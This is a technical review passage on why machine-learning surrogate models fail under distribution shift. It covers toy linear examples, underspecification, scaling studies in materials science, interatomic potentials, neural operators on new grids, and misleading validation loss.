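Suppose a linear classifier gives an input a score of 1 from its genuine features, where any positive score is correct, and also has weights of size 0.01 on 400 independent nuisance features. In the source regime, each nuisance feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Together they typically change the score by about 0.01 × √400 = 0.2, which almost never flips the answer, so test accuracy is high. In the target regime, the average of each nuisance feature moves by 1 in the direction that lowers the score. This changes the score by −0.01 × 400 = −4, to about −3, and the classifier gets nearly every such input wrong.

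The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues generalises this example. It assumes that the nuisance weights are not too small, that the shift changes the nuisance features in a direction that lowers the score on average, and that the original scores are not too large. Under these conditions, the shift flips a correct positive answer with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows roughly in proportion to the number of nuisance features the model uses. This is because the average drop in score grows with that number, while the random variation grows only with its square root.

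The reversal depends largely on the shift pushing against the weights. If the 400 averages had moved by 1 in random directions, their effects would mostly have cancelled, leaving a change of about 0.2. This is why Miller and colleagues, who assume a random direction, get a line, while Sanyal and colleagues get a reversal. Sanyal and colleagues argue that exact cancellation is unlikely in practice and that a slight alignment is enough for a reversal, though a weaker alignment requires more nuisance features.

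A deterministic solver run to convergence gives the same answer every time, so the labels it produces contain no random noise. The mechanism matters more for surrogates trained on measurements or on turbulent flows averaged over too short a time.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Source accuracy sometimes predicts almost nothing about target accuracy. One of the exceptions Miller and colleagues report is tumour detection in tissue images, where the target images come from a hospital that stains and scans its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so unlucky random seeds do not explain it. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, narrowed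 the spread but did not remove it.

D'Amour and colleagues named this problem "underspecification" in 2020. The training data and the test score do not determine which of many equally accurate models the training procedure returns. The two matrices in the previous section that fitted the source data perfectly but disagreed on (1, −1) are an extreme case.

A similar effect appears in models that predict molecular properties. In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tried random training settings for Chemprop, a graph network, and kept those with the lowest out-of-distribution error. This cut the error by 60% for density and by 50% for zero-point vibrational energy, with little change in in-distribution performance. Because they selected the settings on the out-of-distribution test set, these figures overstate the improvement a builder could expect without target data. They still show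 that models much better out of distribution were available, and that a builder could not have identified them from the in-distribution test score.

### Two ways to misread a correlation

A correlation across many models may reflect only a difference between model families. Suppose three large networks and three small ones have the following errors:

| Family | In-distribution errors | Out-of-distribution errors |
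|---|---|---|
| Large networks | 1%, 2%, 3% | 30%, 10%, 20% |
| Small networks | 4%, 5%, 6% | 60%, 40%, 50% |

Across all six networks, the rank correlation is 0.66, but within each family it is −0.5. Choosing by in-distribution error correctly leads a builder to the large networks, but the large network with the lowest error is the worst of the three. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) report the same problem in a stellar-collapse code. The rank correlation across fourteen networks fell from 0.73 to −0.04 when they controlled for family.

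General ability can also create a misleading correlation between two target regimes. More capable language models tend to do better on most tests, so their scores on any two shifted test sets will usually correlate. To correct for this, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses a partial correlation, which subtracts from each score the part that in-distribution performance predicts and then correlates the remainders.

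The correlation between source and target error also depends on how widely the models' source errors vary. Suppose each model's target error equals its source error plus a constant and random scatter with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The correlation is 0.98 if the source errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.45 if they have a standard deviation of 1 point, even though the relation is the same. A weak correlation among the best models therefore doesn't prove that the relation no longer holds. A strong correlation across a wide range of models also doesn't help much with choosing among the best, which is usually the choice a builder faces. Miller and colleagues' models covered a very wide range, since some were trained on only 1% of the data.

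*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) covers a related problem, how well an image classifier recognises unfamiliar inputs. Among versions of one network, this ability had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.38 for versions up to 76% accuracy, the standard version's level, but −0.08 for those from 76% upwards. The correlation across all versions did not show this change.

### Evidence from scientific models

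Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, and it may not carry over to surrogates. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so its error rate cannot exceed 100%. But a surrogate that predicts a number can be wrong by any amount, so a few very large errors can dominate its average error. There is also no direct equivalent of the probit scale for such errors.

Some closer tests come from chemistry. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Fooladi, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models on eight datasets of drug-like molecules, using ten ways of splitting the data. The correlation between in- and out-of-distribution performance was about 0.9 when the test molecules had core structures ("scaffolds") absent from the training set. It was about 0.4 when molecules were grouped by overall chemical similarity and whole groups were held out. The scaffold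 split was only slightly harder than a random split, so the correlation was strong where the shift was mild. But these models were also classifiers, predicting for example whether a molecule blocks an enzyme.

Antoniuk and colleagues tested models that predict numerical properties of molecules, most of them calculated with quantum chemistry, so these models are surrogates in the full sense. They held out molecules with rare values of the target property, mostly very high or very low ones. Across 15 models and ten properties, even the best model's error was three times as high on these molecules as on molecules from the training distribution. The distance correlation between in- and out-of-distribution performance was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means an exact linear relation. For two properties, the dipole moment and the gap between two electron energy levels, they found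 no significant relation, though 15 models are too few to rule one out.

In this benchmark, models that did badly on familiar molecules also did badly on the rare ones, but doing well on familiar molecules did not guarantee doing well on rare ones. In-distribution accuracy was therefore more useful for rejecting models than for choosing among good ones. Pretraining three chemical language models on large collections of molecules cut their average in-distribution error by 12% to 35% but hardly changed their average out-of-distribution error.

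The ranking of two models can also change with the quantity being predicted. *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder, 2026) compares two versions of an interatomic potential for zirconia, one fine-tuned from an existing model and one trained from scratch. The fine-tuned version had lower errors in energy and force, but its mean error in surface energy was 6.0%, against 1.4% for the version trained from scratch. The fine-tuned version was again more accurate for the crystal's vibration frequencies, with an error of 3.1 terahertz against 10.4. Some of the test surfaces resembled the training data, so the reversal did not require an entirely new regime.

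This evidence is limited because these chemistry studies compare at most a few dozen models, whereas the image studies used thousands. The chemistry studies also provide no direct evidence about fluid flow. Nerrise and colleagues compared only five surrogates for flow around cars, and the one with the lowest error on its source dataset had the highest error on one of the new datasets.

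## Does more data, a larger model or longer training close the gap?

When a surrogate fails in a target regime, its builder will usually try more data, a larger model or longer training, because these tend to lower the in-distribution error. Whether they also lower the error in the target regime depends largely on what the training data already cover. In the most extensive test, from materials science, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 out-of-distribution tasks and varied the amount of data and training on some of them (*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*).

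Their surrogates predict formation energy, the difference in energy between a compound and the pure elements it contains. The reference values come from three databases of DFT calculations: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about a million). For each task, the researchers removed one group of materials from the training set and tested on that group. The group was either all materials containing a given element, all those containing any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a given symmetry.

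They compared five types of model. The errors below are for a random split of the Materials Project, in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

| Model | Input | In-distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN, a graph network | Graph of the crystal | 0.033 |
| GMP, a neural network | Features of the electron density | 0.052 |
| LLM-Prop, a language model | Text description of the crystal | 0.063 |
| XGBoost, a sequence of decision trees | 273 chemical and structural descriptors | 0.078 |
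| Random forest, an average of decision trees | The same descriptors | 0.090 |

### Most of the tasks were easy

When Li and colleagues left out one element at a time, ALIGNN reached an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks and XGBoost in 68%. These scores are surprisingly high, since the training set contained no bonds between the missing element and any other. But most of the models describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a missing element often falls between elements in the training set. LLM-Prop receives only the element's symbol as text, and it was the worst model in most of these tasks despite its good in-distribution score.

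These easy tasks didn't need much data either. The researchers trained XGBoost on about 1,200 structures made only from the six neighbouring metals from chromium to copper, leaving out one metal at a time. R² on the left-out metal ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.93 in distribution.

ALIGNN did even better on new symmetries, scoring above 0.95 for every symmetry class (space group) left out of training. A slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into a non-cubic one, so removing all the cubic crystals leaves many near-copies of them in the training set.

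The clear failures were mostly on nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, R² was negative, which is worse than predicting the mean. The random forest, the weakest model in distribution on this database, ranked first or second on all three elements, possibly because a forest averages values from its training data, so its predictions cannot fall outside their range.

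To find out what separated the easy tasks from the hard ones, the researchers compressed the features each model used to represent materials to two dimensions. They then estimated how densely the training materials filled the area around each test material, and counted the test material as inside the training region if the density was high enough.

| Left out of training | Share of test materials inside the training region |
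|---|---|
| Elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Compounds of five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

Predictions had an R² above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds inside the region and near 0 for those outside it. Density predicted the error on any single material only roughly, but it separated the two groups well. Most of the 700 tasks therefore tested interpolation, even though each removed a whole category of materials.

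### Where more data did harm

On the easy tasks, more training data reduced error, as is usually expected. For compounds of five or more elements, error fell steadily as the training set grew and was even lower than the in-distribution error. Li and colleagues found no sudden improvement, and simple decision trees also succeed on these compounds, although earlier work had presented this success as an ability that emerges with scale.

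On the hard tasks, however, more training data could increase the error. When ALIGNN was trained on Materials Project data without fluorine, its error on fluorine compounds rose as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 materials. When hydrogen was left out instead, the error on hydrogen compounds first fell and then rose. On the larger OQMD database, the error on hydrogen compounds increased fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials, while the in-distribution error kept falling. A model trained on 1% of the hydrogen-free materials made errors centred on zero, but one trained on all of them systematically overestimated the energy.

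Longer training had a similar effect. XGBoost adds trees in rounds, and its error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds, then rose continuously. On the other hard tasks, error generally rose or stayed flat after about 20 passes through the data.

The earlier proof for the string, in which unseen directions receive no gradient, explains why more of the same data might not help, but not why the error would grow. A small example shows one way the error can grow. Suppose y = x between 0 and 1, and we fit a line with a penalty on steep slopes. The line passes through the centre of the data at (0.5, 0.5), and with n training points its slope is n/(n + 100). The true curve bends outside the training interval, so the correct value at x = 3 is not 3.

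| Training points | Slope | RMSE from 0 to 1 | Prediction at x = 3 | Error if the truth is 0.5 | Error if the truth is 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

With few points, the penalty keeps the line flat. With more points, the line follows the source trend more closely, which is correct only inside the interval. Depending on the true value at x = 3, the error there either rises throughout, as the materials models' error did for fluorine, or falls and then rises, as it did for hydrogen. Longer training can have the same effect, because a slope that starts at zero also grows gradually during training. It is not known whether this explains the results for the materials models, and Li and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

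They also chose each model's settings once, using in-distribution data, and kept them for every task. Other settings might have worked better on the hard elements, as they did for two of the molecular properties Antoniuk and colleagues tested.

### Models trained on far larger datasets

A million materials is small by recent standards, so the gap may close at a larger scale. Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, using potentials that other groups had pretrained on millions of structures. They designed five tasks in which the training molecules contain all the parts needed to build the test molecules.

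| Task | Training molecules | Test molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Chain extension | Plain carbon chains of 2–6 atoms | Chains of 7–13 atoms |
| Fusion | Alcohols and aldehydes | Carboxylic acids, whose acid group combines the two |
| Duplication | Chains with one acid group | Chains with two acid groups |
| Combination | Chains with two acid groups or two amine groups | Chains with one of each |
| Fission | Chains with one acid group | Alcohols and aldehydes |

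The in-distribution test used new snapshots of the training molecules in motion. Many models did fairly well on chain extension, especially at predicting forces. On the other tasks, errors were often ten times as high as in distribution. MACE, the best of the models trained from scratch, had an energy error more than 100 times higher on fusion than in distribution, and about 1,000 times higher on duplication. Dividing the energies by the number of atoms did not remove the gap, so the larger size of some test molecules does not explain it.

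The pretrained models did not consistently do better than models trained from scratch, even after fine-tuning on each task. The largest pretrained version of MACE had the lowest out-of-distribution errors on duplication, but on chain extension, MACE trained from scratch beat all the pretrained models. On combination, a pretrained model called UMA had almost no transfer gap, but MACE trained from scratch was more accurate on the test molecules, which is possible because the gap can be small when errors are high both in and out of distribution.

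Nourollah and colleagues also varied the length of fine-tuning. For the smallest pretrained MACE, going from 25 to 2,000 passes through the data lowered the error both in and out of distribution. The in-distribution error fell faster, so the ratio of out-of-distribution to in-distribution error grew from 1.4 to 3.0 for forces and from 4 to 46 for energy. This ratio can grow even when the difference between the errors shrinks. For example, if the in-distribution energy error had fallen from 10 to 0.5 and the out-of-distribution error from 40 to 23, the ratio would have risen from 4 to 46 while the difference fell from 30 to 22.5. Longer fine-tuning was worth doing here, but it made the in-distribution test error a much worse guide to the error on new molecules.

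The evidence on model size is mixed. In searches over model settings, smaller networks often predicted energy out of distribution better than larger ones. On duplication, however, the largest pretrained MACE clearly beat the small and medium versions on the new molecules, although all three had similar in-distribution errors.

### The kind of data mattered more than the model

The strongest evidence about training data comes from *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Mehdizadeh and Schindler, 2025). The study tested 19 existing potentials on cleavage energy, the energy per unit area needed to split a crystal along a plane. The test set contained 36,718 surfaces of metallic compounds, and none of the models had trained on it. Several architectures were available in versions trained on different datasets.

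| Architecture | Training dataset | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| eSEN | OMat24 | 2.9% |
| eSEN | MPtrj | 14.7% |
| GRACE | OMat24 | 6.9% |
| GRACE | MPtrj | 13.6% |
| EquiformerV2 | OMat24 | 3.7% |
| EquiformerV2 | OC20 | 62.7% |
| None (always predicts the mean) | – | 28.6% |

MPtrj consists mostly of crystals near equilibrium, where the forces on the atoms are small. OMat24 includes crystals with randomly displaced atoms and crystals at temperatures up to 3,000 kelvin. Splitting a crystal breaks bonds, so these distorted structures are probably more relevant to the task.

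OC20 is the largest of the three, with about 265 million calculations of molecules on catalyst surfaces, yet the model trained on it did worse than predicting the mean. Mehdizadeh and Schindler suggest this is because OC20 contains no bulk crystals. Computing a cleavage energy requires subtracting the energy of the bulk crystal from that of the slab with the exposed surface, so the model has to predict both.

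Model size made little difference among the best models. UMA, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a median error of 2.8%, compared with 2.9% for a 30-million-parameter eSEN model trained on the same dataset. Architecture mattered, since GRACE's error was more than twice eSEN's on the same data. Changing the training dataset from MPtrj to OMat24 cut eSEN's error by a factor of five.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the amount. OMat24 has 101 million structures, 64 times as many as MPtrj's 1.58 million, so some of the improvement may come from its size. OC20 shows that a model trained on a huge dataset can still fail, but it is an extreme case because an entire ingredient of the calculation is missing. As a small exception to OMat24's advantage, the ORB model had a median error of 5.1% when trained on a smaller mix of equilibrium-focused data and 6.0%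 when trained on OMat24.

### Separating quantity from diversity

*Exploiting redundancy in large materials datasets for efficient machine learning with less data* (Li, Persaud and colleagues, 2023) separated the amount of training data from its variety by using an algorithm to discard materials that resembled many others. The discarded materials had added little to accuracy, either in or out of distribution. In the most extreme case, discarding 95% of the data raised the in-distribution error by no more than about 10%. On materials added to the databases in later releases, models trained on 5% to 30% of the data, depending on the database, did nearly as well as models trained on all of it. Both did badly on these new materials. Even with all the data, the error was often more than three times the in-distribution error.

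The opposite experiment keeps the amount of data fixed and adds variety. Solt, Pober and Bach (2026) did this in *Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization*, which studies the period in the early universe when radiation from the first galaxies ionised the hydrogen between them. They trained networks on simulated maps of the radio signal from the remaining neutral hydrogen to infer how long reionization lasted. The networks work backwards from a simulator's output, so they aren't surrogates for the simulator, but they face the same problem when the simulator changes.

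The researchers used four simulators, three of them variants of one program. They trained each network on 2,400 simulated histories, either all from one simulator or split equally among two or three. They then tested each network on the simulators missing from its training data.

| Simulators in training | Histories from each | In-distribution MSE | MSE on unseen simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
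| 2 | 1,200 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 800 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The error on unseen simulators fell by about 60% with no extra data. The in-distribution error rose slightly, so a builder who compared only in-distribution test scores would have chosen the single-simulator network, the worst of the three in the target regime. The lowest average error on unseen simulators was still about four times the in-distribution error, and performance did not clearly improve on the fourth simulator, which differed most from the others.

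Part of the gain may come from the greater chance that a larger set of simulators includes a close relative of the unseen one, rather than from diversity itself. Two of the simulators differ only in how they mark regions as ionised, and networks transferred easily between them. Training on only one of the pair gave an MSE of 0.02 on the other, and adding the two less similar simulators raised it to 0.06 because they took the place of more relevant data. But adding the most dissimilar simulator to one of the pair lowered the error on the remaining variant from 0.28 to 0.20. A builder who knows which source is closest to the target may do best to train on that source alone. Solt and colleagues want to apply their networks to the real universe, where nobody knows which simulator is closest, so a mixture is safer.

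More varied training data helps only if it supplies what was missing. Nourollah and colleagues made a second version of their chain-extension task, using alcohols and carboxylic acids. The training set included every chain length and both types of molecule, but not every combination. For example, it had long alcohols and medium-length acids, while the test set had medium-length alcohols and long acids. Nearly all the models now had similar errors in and out of distribution. This suggests that they could apply what they learned about length in one type of molecule to the other, although the comparison was not perfectly controlled because the test molecules had changed too.

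The same approach failed for fusion. The researchers added amines and amides to the training set because an amide combines a carbonyl group with an amine much as an acid combines one with an alcohol. The models' errors on carboxylic acids hardly changed. The models apparently treated amides as just another kind of molecule, whereas a chemist might see them as an example of how to combine two groups.

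### When validation loss rises but the model improves

Builders often stop training when the validation loss, the training objective computed on held-out data, begins to rise. The fluorine results seem to support stopping early, but in two other settings this rule would have stopped training too soon.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, studied robot imitation by training four types of model to copy a human operator who used a robot arm to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The models receive camera images and joint positions and return the next movements. For two of them, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the loss on 25 held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold during training. But the error in their movements stayed roughly level when they trained on few demonstrations, and fell by up to 29% when they trained on many. Stopping at the lowest validation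 loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through its training schedule.

These two models generate movements by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Their loss measures how well they remove noise added to a demonstration, averaged over all noise levels. After long training, they move noisy inputs strongly towards movements from the training set, which makes many individual noise removals worse for an unseen demonstration. But the robot uses only the result of the full sequence of steps, and that result improved. For a third model, ACT, the loss is itself an error in the predicted movements, and the two measures agreed.

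Cowling measured success on the real robot only for this task and only at the end of training, so it is unknown whether success rose as the movements became more accurate. Removing some of the training data helped Diffusion Policy. The policy often left the arm motionless, probably because each recording began with the operator holding it still. Cutting these idle openings raised its success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

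The other setting is language-model agents that carry out tasks in text-based simulations. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such agents on some groups of tasks and tested them on those groups and on new ones. Validation loss reached its minimum early (in household tasks, within the first few passes through the data) and then rose. Success often kept improving much longer on both the familiar and the new groups, sometimes until near the end of 50 passes, although in some runs it dropped sharply late in training.

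The loss here depends on the probability the model gives to the expert's next words, while success depends on the action it takes. Suppose a model makes two decisions, each between a right and a wrong action. Early in training it gives the right action a probability of 0.45 both times, so it chooses wrongly both times, with an average loss of 0.80. Later it gives the right action 0.99 in one case and 0.01 in the other. It now gets one decision right, but the average loss has risen to 2.31 because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. An agent can also complete a task by a different route from the expert's, which raises the loss without affecting success.

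In both settings, the rising loss is computed on held-out data from the source regime and measures something other than the output the user needs. It is therefore a poor measure, with or without a shift. In the fluorine case, by contrast, the in-distribution error kept falling while the error in the energy, which is the quantity the user wants, rose on the new compounds. A builder can fix the poor measure by scoring the final output, but fixing the fluorine problem requires information about the target regime.

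The agents also needed information about the new kinds of task. After ordinary fine-tuning for a fixed ten passes, one model succeeded in 98.6% of household tasks from familiar groups but only 34.4% of those from new groups. Ferraz and colleagues then trained it to consult records of earlier attempts, giving it two with each task. Its success rate on tasks from the new groups was 41.5% when the records came from a library of 1,748 from the familiar groups, and 83.6% when they came from a library of just 15 from the new groups.

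## Why do architectures with similar test error transfer differently?

When more than one function fits the training data, the surrogate's architecture helps determine which one it learns. In the two-point example, suppose the reference process is still A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], but every training input is now a multiple of (1, 0), whose correct output is (2, 1). An unrestricted matrix that starts at zero learns [[2, 0], [1, 0]]. It is exact on the training inputs, but it returns (0, 0) for (0, 1), where the correct output is (1, 2).

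Suppose the builder instead requires the same rule at both points, so the matrix has the form [[a, b], [b, a]]. The same data now give a = 2 and b = 1, and the surrogate also predicts the correct output for (0, 1), which was not in the training data. Both surrogates have zero error on any test set from the source regime.

The restriction helps only if it is true. If the second point responded more strongly, so that A = [[2, 1], [1, 3]], the restricted surrogate would still return (1, 2) for (0, 1) instead of (1, 3). Adding (0, 1) to the training data would not fix this, because the best fit would then be a = 2.5, which is wrong at both points.

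Researchers call this tendency to end up with some solutions rather than others that fit equally well an inductive bias.

### What each design builds in

| Design | Built-in restriction | Shift it should help with | Shift it cannot help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | The same local rule applies everywhere | Familiar local patterns in new arrangements | A change in the local rule itself |
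| Periodic padding | Opposite edges of the grid are neighbours | Patterns that cross an edge | Walls, inlets and other boundaries |
| Spectral truncation | Learned filters act only on the longest waves | New large-scale shapes in smooth fields | Fine detail absent from training |
| Attention | Very little: any two places can interact | New long-range combinations, if the data teach the rule | Any shift that depends on a rule the data do not teach |
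| Rotation symmetry | Turning the input turns the output | New orientations | New elements or new distances between atoms |
| Forces from the slope of an energy | Forces do no net work around a closed path | Energy drift on unfamiliar structures | Errors in the energy itself |

None of these designs helps with a physics shift that the surrogate has no information about.

Giving a surrogate the boundary conditions as an input does not always make it transfer. *One Operator to Rule Them All?* (2026) trained Fourier Neural Operators (FNOs) with this input. One had a relative L2 error of 0.078 on the family of boundary conditions it was trained on and 0.489 on another family. A second, trained on that other family, had errors of 0.102 on its own family and 0.601 on the first. Without the boundary input, the error was about 1 on both families, no better than predicting zero everywhere. The models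 with the input used the boundary information but did not learn a rule that covered both families.

### Convolutions against transformers

Nguyen and Sandfeld simulated dynamics that should suit convolution and periodic padding, because each equation applies one local rule across a square whose opposite edges join. The equations came from five families: a substance carried along by a flow, diffusion, moving crystal defects (dislocations), a stirred fluid, and the Gray–Scott model of two reacting chemicals. Ten datasets covered these families, and each had 100 training simulations on a 64 × 64 grid.

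They compared their periodic U-Net with four other designs. ViT, a vision transformer, cuts the field into patches and relates them by attention. PDE-Transformer adapts attention to physical fields. AFNO mixes patches through their wave components, and KAN-UNet is a U-Net whose filters apply learned polynomials. On new simulations from the source regime, the periodic U-Net had the lowest error on eight of the ten datasets, and KAN-UNet had the lowest on the other two.

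The researchers tested new starting patterns on only two datasets. On one Gray–Scott dataset, the order at the top and bottom stayed the same:

| Model | In-distribution RMSE | Out-of-distribution RMSE, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic U-Net | 0.028 | 0.040 and 0.043 |
| ViT | 9.1 | 67 and 206 |

The data lie between −1 and 1, so an error of 9.1 means that ViT had already failed in the source regime. Its result is therefore not an example of similar test errors leading to different transfer.

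On the dislocation dataset, KAN-UNet had the lowest in-distribution error, 0.025, and AFNO was competitive. But on the two tests with only a few loops or lines, AFNO became unstable and had the highest errors of all the models, 0.235 and 0.207. Both U-Nets stayed close to the reference.

These results fit the idea that local, shared filters help when familiar local behaviour appears in a new arrangement. They provide little evidence about periodic padding, because every model except ViT had some way of joining the edges, and the researchers did not test the U-Net without periodic padding. They also used the same training settings throughout, which may have suited the U-Nets better. With 20 dislocation simulations, the periodic U-Net was already near its lowest in-distribution error, while the transformers and AFNO improved more with additional simulations. A model with fewer built-in restrictions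 has to learn more of the rule from data, so its disadvantage might shrink with larger training sets.

### Robustness that came from predicting few links

A small drop in accuracy under shift can also mean that a model had learned little to begin with. Zhu, Qiao and Ran (2026), in *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*, studied the inverse problem of inferring a system's structure from its behaviour. The system was 12 spins, tiny magnets that influence each other along certain links. The networks were given the magnetisation of each spin over time and had to decide which of the 66 possible pairs were linked.

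Five networks trained on 35,000 simulated trajectories ranked differently on familiar and new arrangements of links. On familiar arrangements, the transformer was the most accurate and a three-layer convolutional network the least. On new arrangements, the convolutional networks were more accurate than the transformer. Training on more arrangements also seemed to help the three-layer network, whose accuracy on new arrangements rose from about 56% to 61% when the number of training arrangements rose from 10 to 50.

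But only 25 of the 66 pairs were linked, so a model that predicts no links scores 62.1%. Zhu and colleagues therefore counted the links each network predicted. On familiar arrangements, the three-layer network's count fell from about 18 to about 3 as the number of training arrangements grew. Picking 18 pairs at random as linked would classify 55.5% of all pairs correctly on average, and picking 3 would classify 61.0% correctly. If the network predicted similar numbers of links on new arrangements, random guessing would account for the whole improvement.

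When trained on 50 arrangements, the transformer still predicted about 23 links. When it puts those links in the wrong places, it loses more accuracy than a network that predicts almost none. Placing 23 links at random would give an accuracy of 53.7%.

The size of the drop in accuracy was misleading in the same way when the temperature changed. The transformer's accuracy fell from about 90% at the training temperature to 75% at the lowest one, while the three-layer convolutional network stayed near 63%. The convolutional network predicted about 3 links at every temperature, so its smaller drop doesn't show that it was more robust. It did overtake the transformer at high temperatures, but all five networks were below 62.1% there.

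In a control with 33 linked pairs, where predicting no links scores only 50%, several networks predicted roughly the right number of links over a wide range of temperatures. The near-empty predictions therefore came from the combination of the architecture and the imbalanced data.

### A new grid is a new regime

Many papers report that a neural operator trained on a coarse grid also works on a finer one without further training. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) separated two effects of refining a grid, which adds points and allows the grid to represent shorter waves. A grid with r points per side can represent waves only up to frequency r/2.

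To change only the number of points, they removed all waves above frequency 8 from data on flow through a porous material, trained an FNO on a 16 × 16 grid and tested it on grids of up to 128 × 128. The finer grids added no new frequencies, yet the error rose sharply, and the FNO's output contained waves above frequency 8, which were absent from both the training and test data. To change only the waves, they kept the grid at 128 × 128, trained on waves up to frequency 8 and tested on waves up to 16, 32 and 64. The error grew with the difference between the training and test frequency limits.

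The first failure is surprising because the FNO's filters act on waves rather than grid points. One cause is aliasing, in which a wave too short for the grid looks like a longer one. Suppose a layer squares its input, so that a wave of frequency 6 produces one of frequency 12. A 32-point grid can represent the new wave, but on a 16-point grid it is indistinguishable from a wave of frequency 16 − 12 = 4. The next layer therefore receives different signals on the two grids, even though both can represent the original wave. Real networks use other nonlinear functions, but these also create new frequencies.

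Sakarvadia and colleagues tested two proposed remedies. A penalty for violating the governing equation raised the test error at every weight they tried. Convolutional neural operators (CNOs), which convert every input to the training grid and back, avoided aliasing but could not produce waves shorter than those in the training data. Training on several resolutions worked, even when most of the examples were coarse and took little compute to generate. Training on two resolutions mainly helped at those two, so the improvement came from including the target grids in the training data rather than from a general ability to change resolution.

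No architecture can remove this problem entirely. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, constructed a family of linear processes whose outputs agree at every coarse grid point but differ in between. A single training example is enough for zero error on the coarse grid. On a grid m times finer, any surrogate, however many coarse examples it has seen, has a mean squared error of at least

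(a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

for at least one process in the family. Here a is a lower limit on the size of the input values, which lie between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and m = 2, the error is at least 0.125.

This worst case requires outputs that can jump between neighbouring grid points. Subedi and Tewari also prove that transfer to a finer grid is possible when both the true outputs and the surrogate's outputs are smooth enough, as they are for many diffusion-type equations. This may be why some papers report successful transfer.

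### Conserving energy on unfamiliar structures

Some interatomic potentials predict forces directly instead of calculating them from the slope of the energy. Direct prediction needs only a half to a third of the computation, according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), and sometimes gives lower benchmark errors for both energies and forces, probably because the model can fit the two separately.

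The kind of force error matters as well as its size. Suppose an atom repeatedly travels around a loop of length 1, and the predicted force is wrong by 0.01, always in the direction of travel. Each lap adds 0.01 to the atom's energy, so after 100 laps it has gained 1. This cannot happen if the predicted forces are the slope of an energy, because any energy the error adds on one part of the loop is removed on the rest.

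The wrong model may even have the better test score. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) constructs two models of a two-atom molecule with identical forces and therefore identical force errors. These forces are the exact slope of the first model's energy, which is slightly wrong, but not of the second's, which is correct. The second model scores better even though its energy and forces are inconsistent.

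*MLIP Arena* (2025), a benchmark of interatomic potentials, tested whether models still conserve energy under distribution shift. It ran 5-picosecond simulations from structures in each model's training set, with starting velocities set for 1,000 kelvin. The simulated systems exchanged no heat with their surroundings, so their total energy should have stayed constant. For each half-picosecond window, the benchmark recorded the change in energy and a measure of how much the structure differed from those in MPtrj, the dataset of mostly near-equilibrium crystals.

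In simulations using models that predict forces directly, such as ORB and Equiformer, the energy changed more on less familiar structures, and the structures became less familiar as the simulation went on. Simulations using models that calculate forces from the slope of a predicted energy showed little connection between unfamiliarity and energy change, and they did not drift away from familiar structures in this way.

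The results for rotation were similar. When a structure rotates, the correct forces rotate with it. ORB's architecture does not enforce this symmetry, and two versions of the model violated it more severely on less familiar structures. So a model can learn a symmetry from its training data and approximate it well on similar structures, but fail to maintain it on less familiar ones.

The models in *MLIP Arena* differ in more than how they compute forces, and two other studies show that computing forces as the slope of an energy doesn't guarantee that a model conserves energy. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) found that a model that computes forces this way still failed to conserve energy when its list of neighbouring atoms changed abruptly, because the energy then jumped. Training also matters. In *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), an undertrained version of a silicon potential drifted more than 100 times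 as fast as a fully trained version of the same architecture.

### One architecture, three different winners

A model can also conserve an energy that is badly wrong. *Migration as a Probe* (Cao and Clancy, 2025) compares four versions of MACE, a potential that has rotation symmetry and computes forces from the slope of an energy, on antimony telluride, a layered crystal, with added chromium atoms. One version was trained from scratch on about 20,000 configurations of this material. Another was pretrained on a wide range of materials and left unchanged. The other two were fine-tuned from that pretrained model, one on data at 600 kelvin and one on data at three temperatures.

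All four versions reproduced the crystal's equilibrium structure. The researchers then calculated the energy barrier that a chromium atom must cross to move. On a path through the gap between two layers, where the surroundings resemble the training data, the true barrier is 0.34 eV. The errors were 0.16 eV for the version fine-tuned at 600 kelvin, about 0.7 eV for the unchanged pretrained version, and more than 4 eV for the version trained from scratch.

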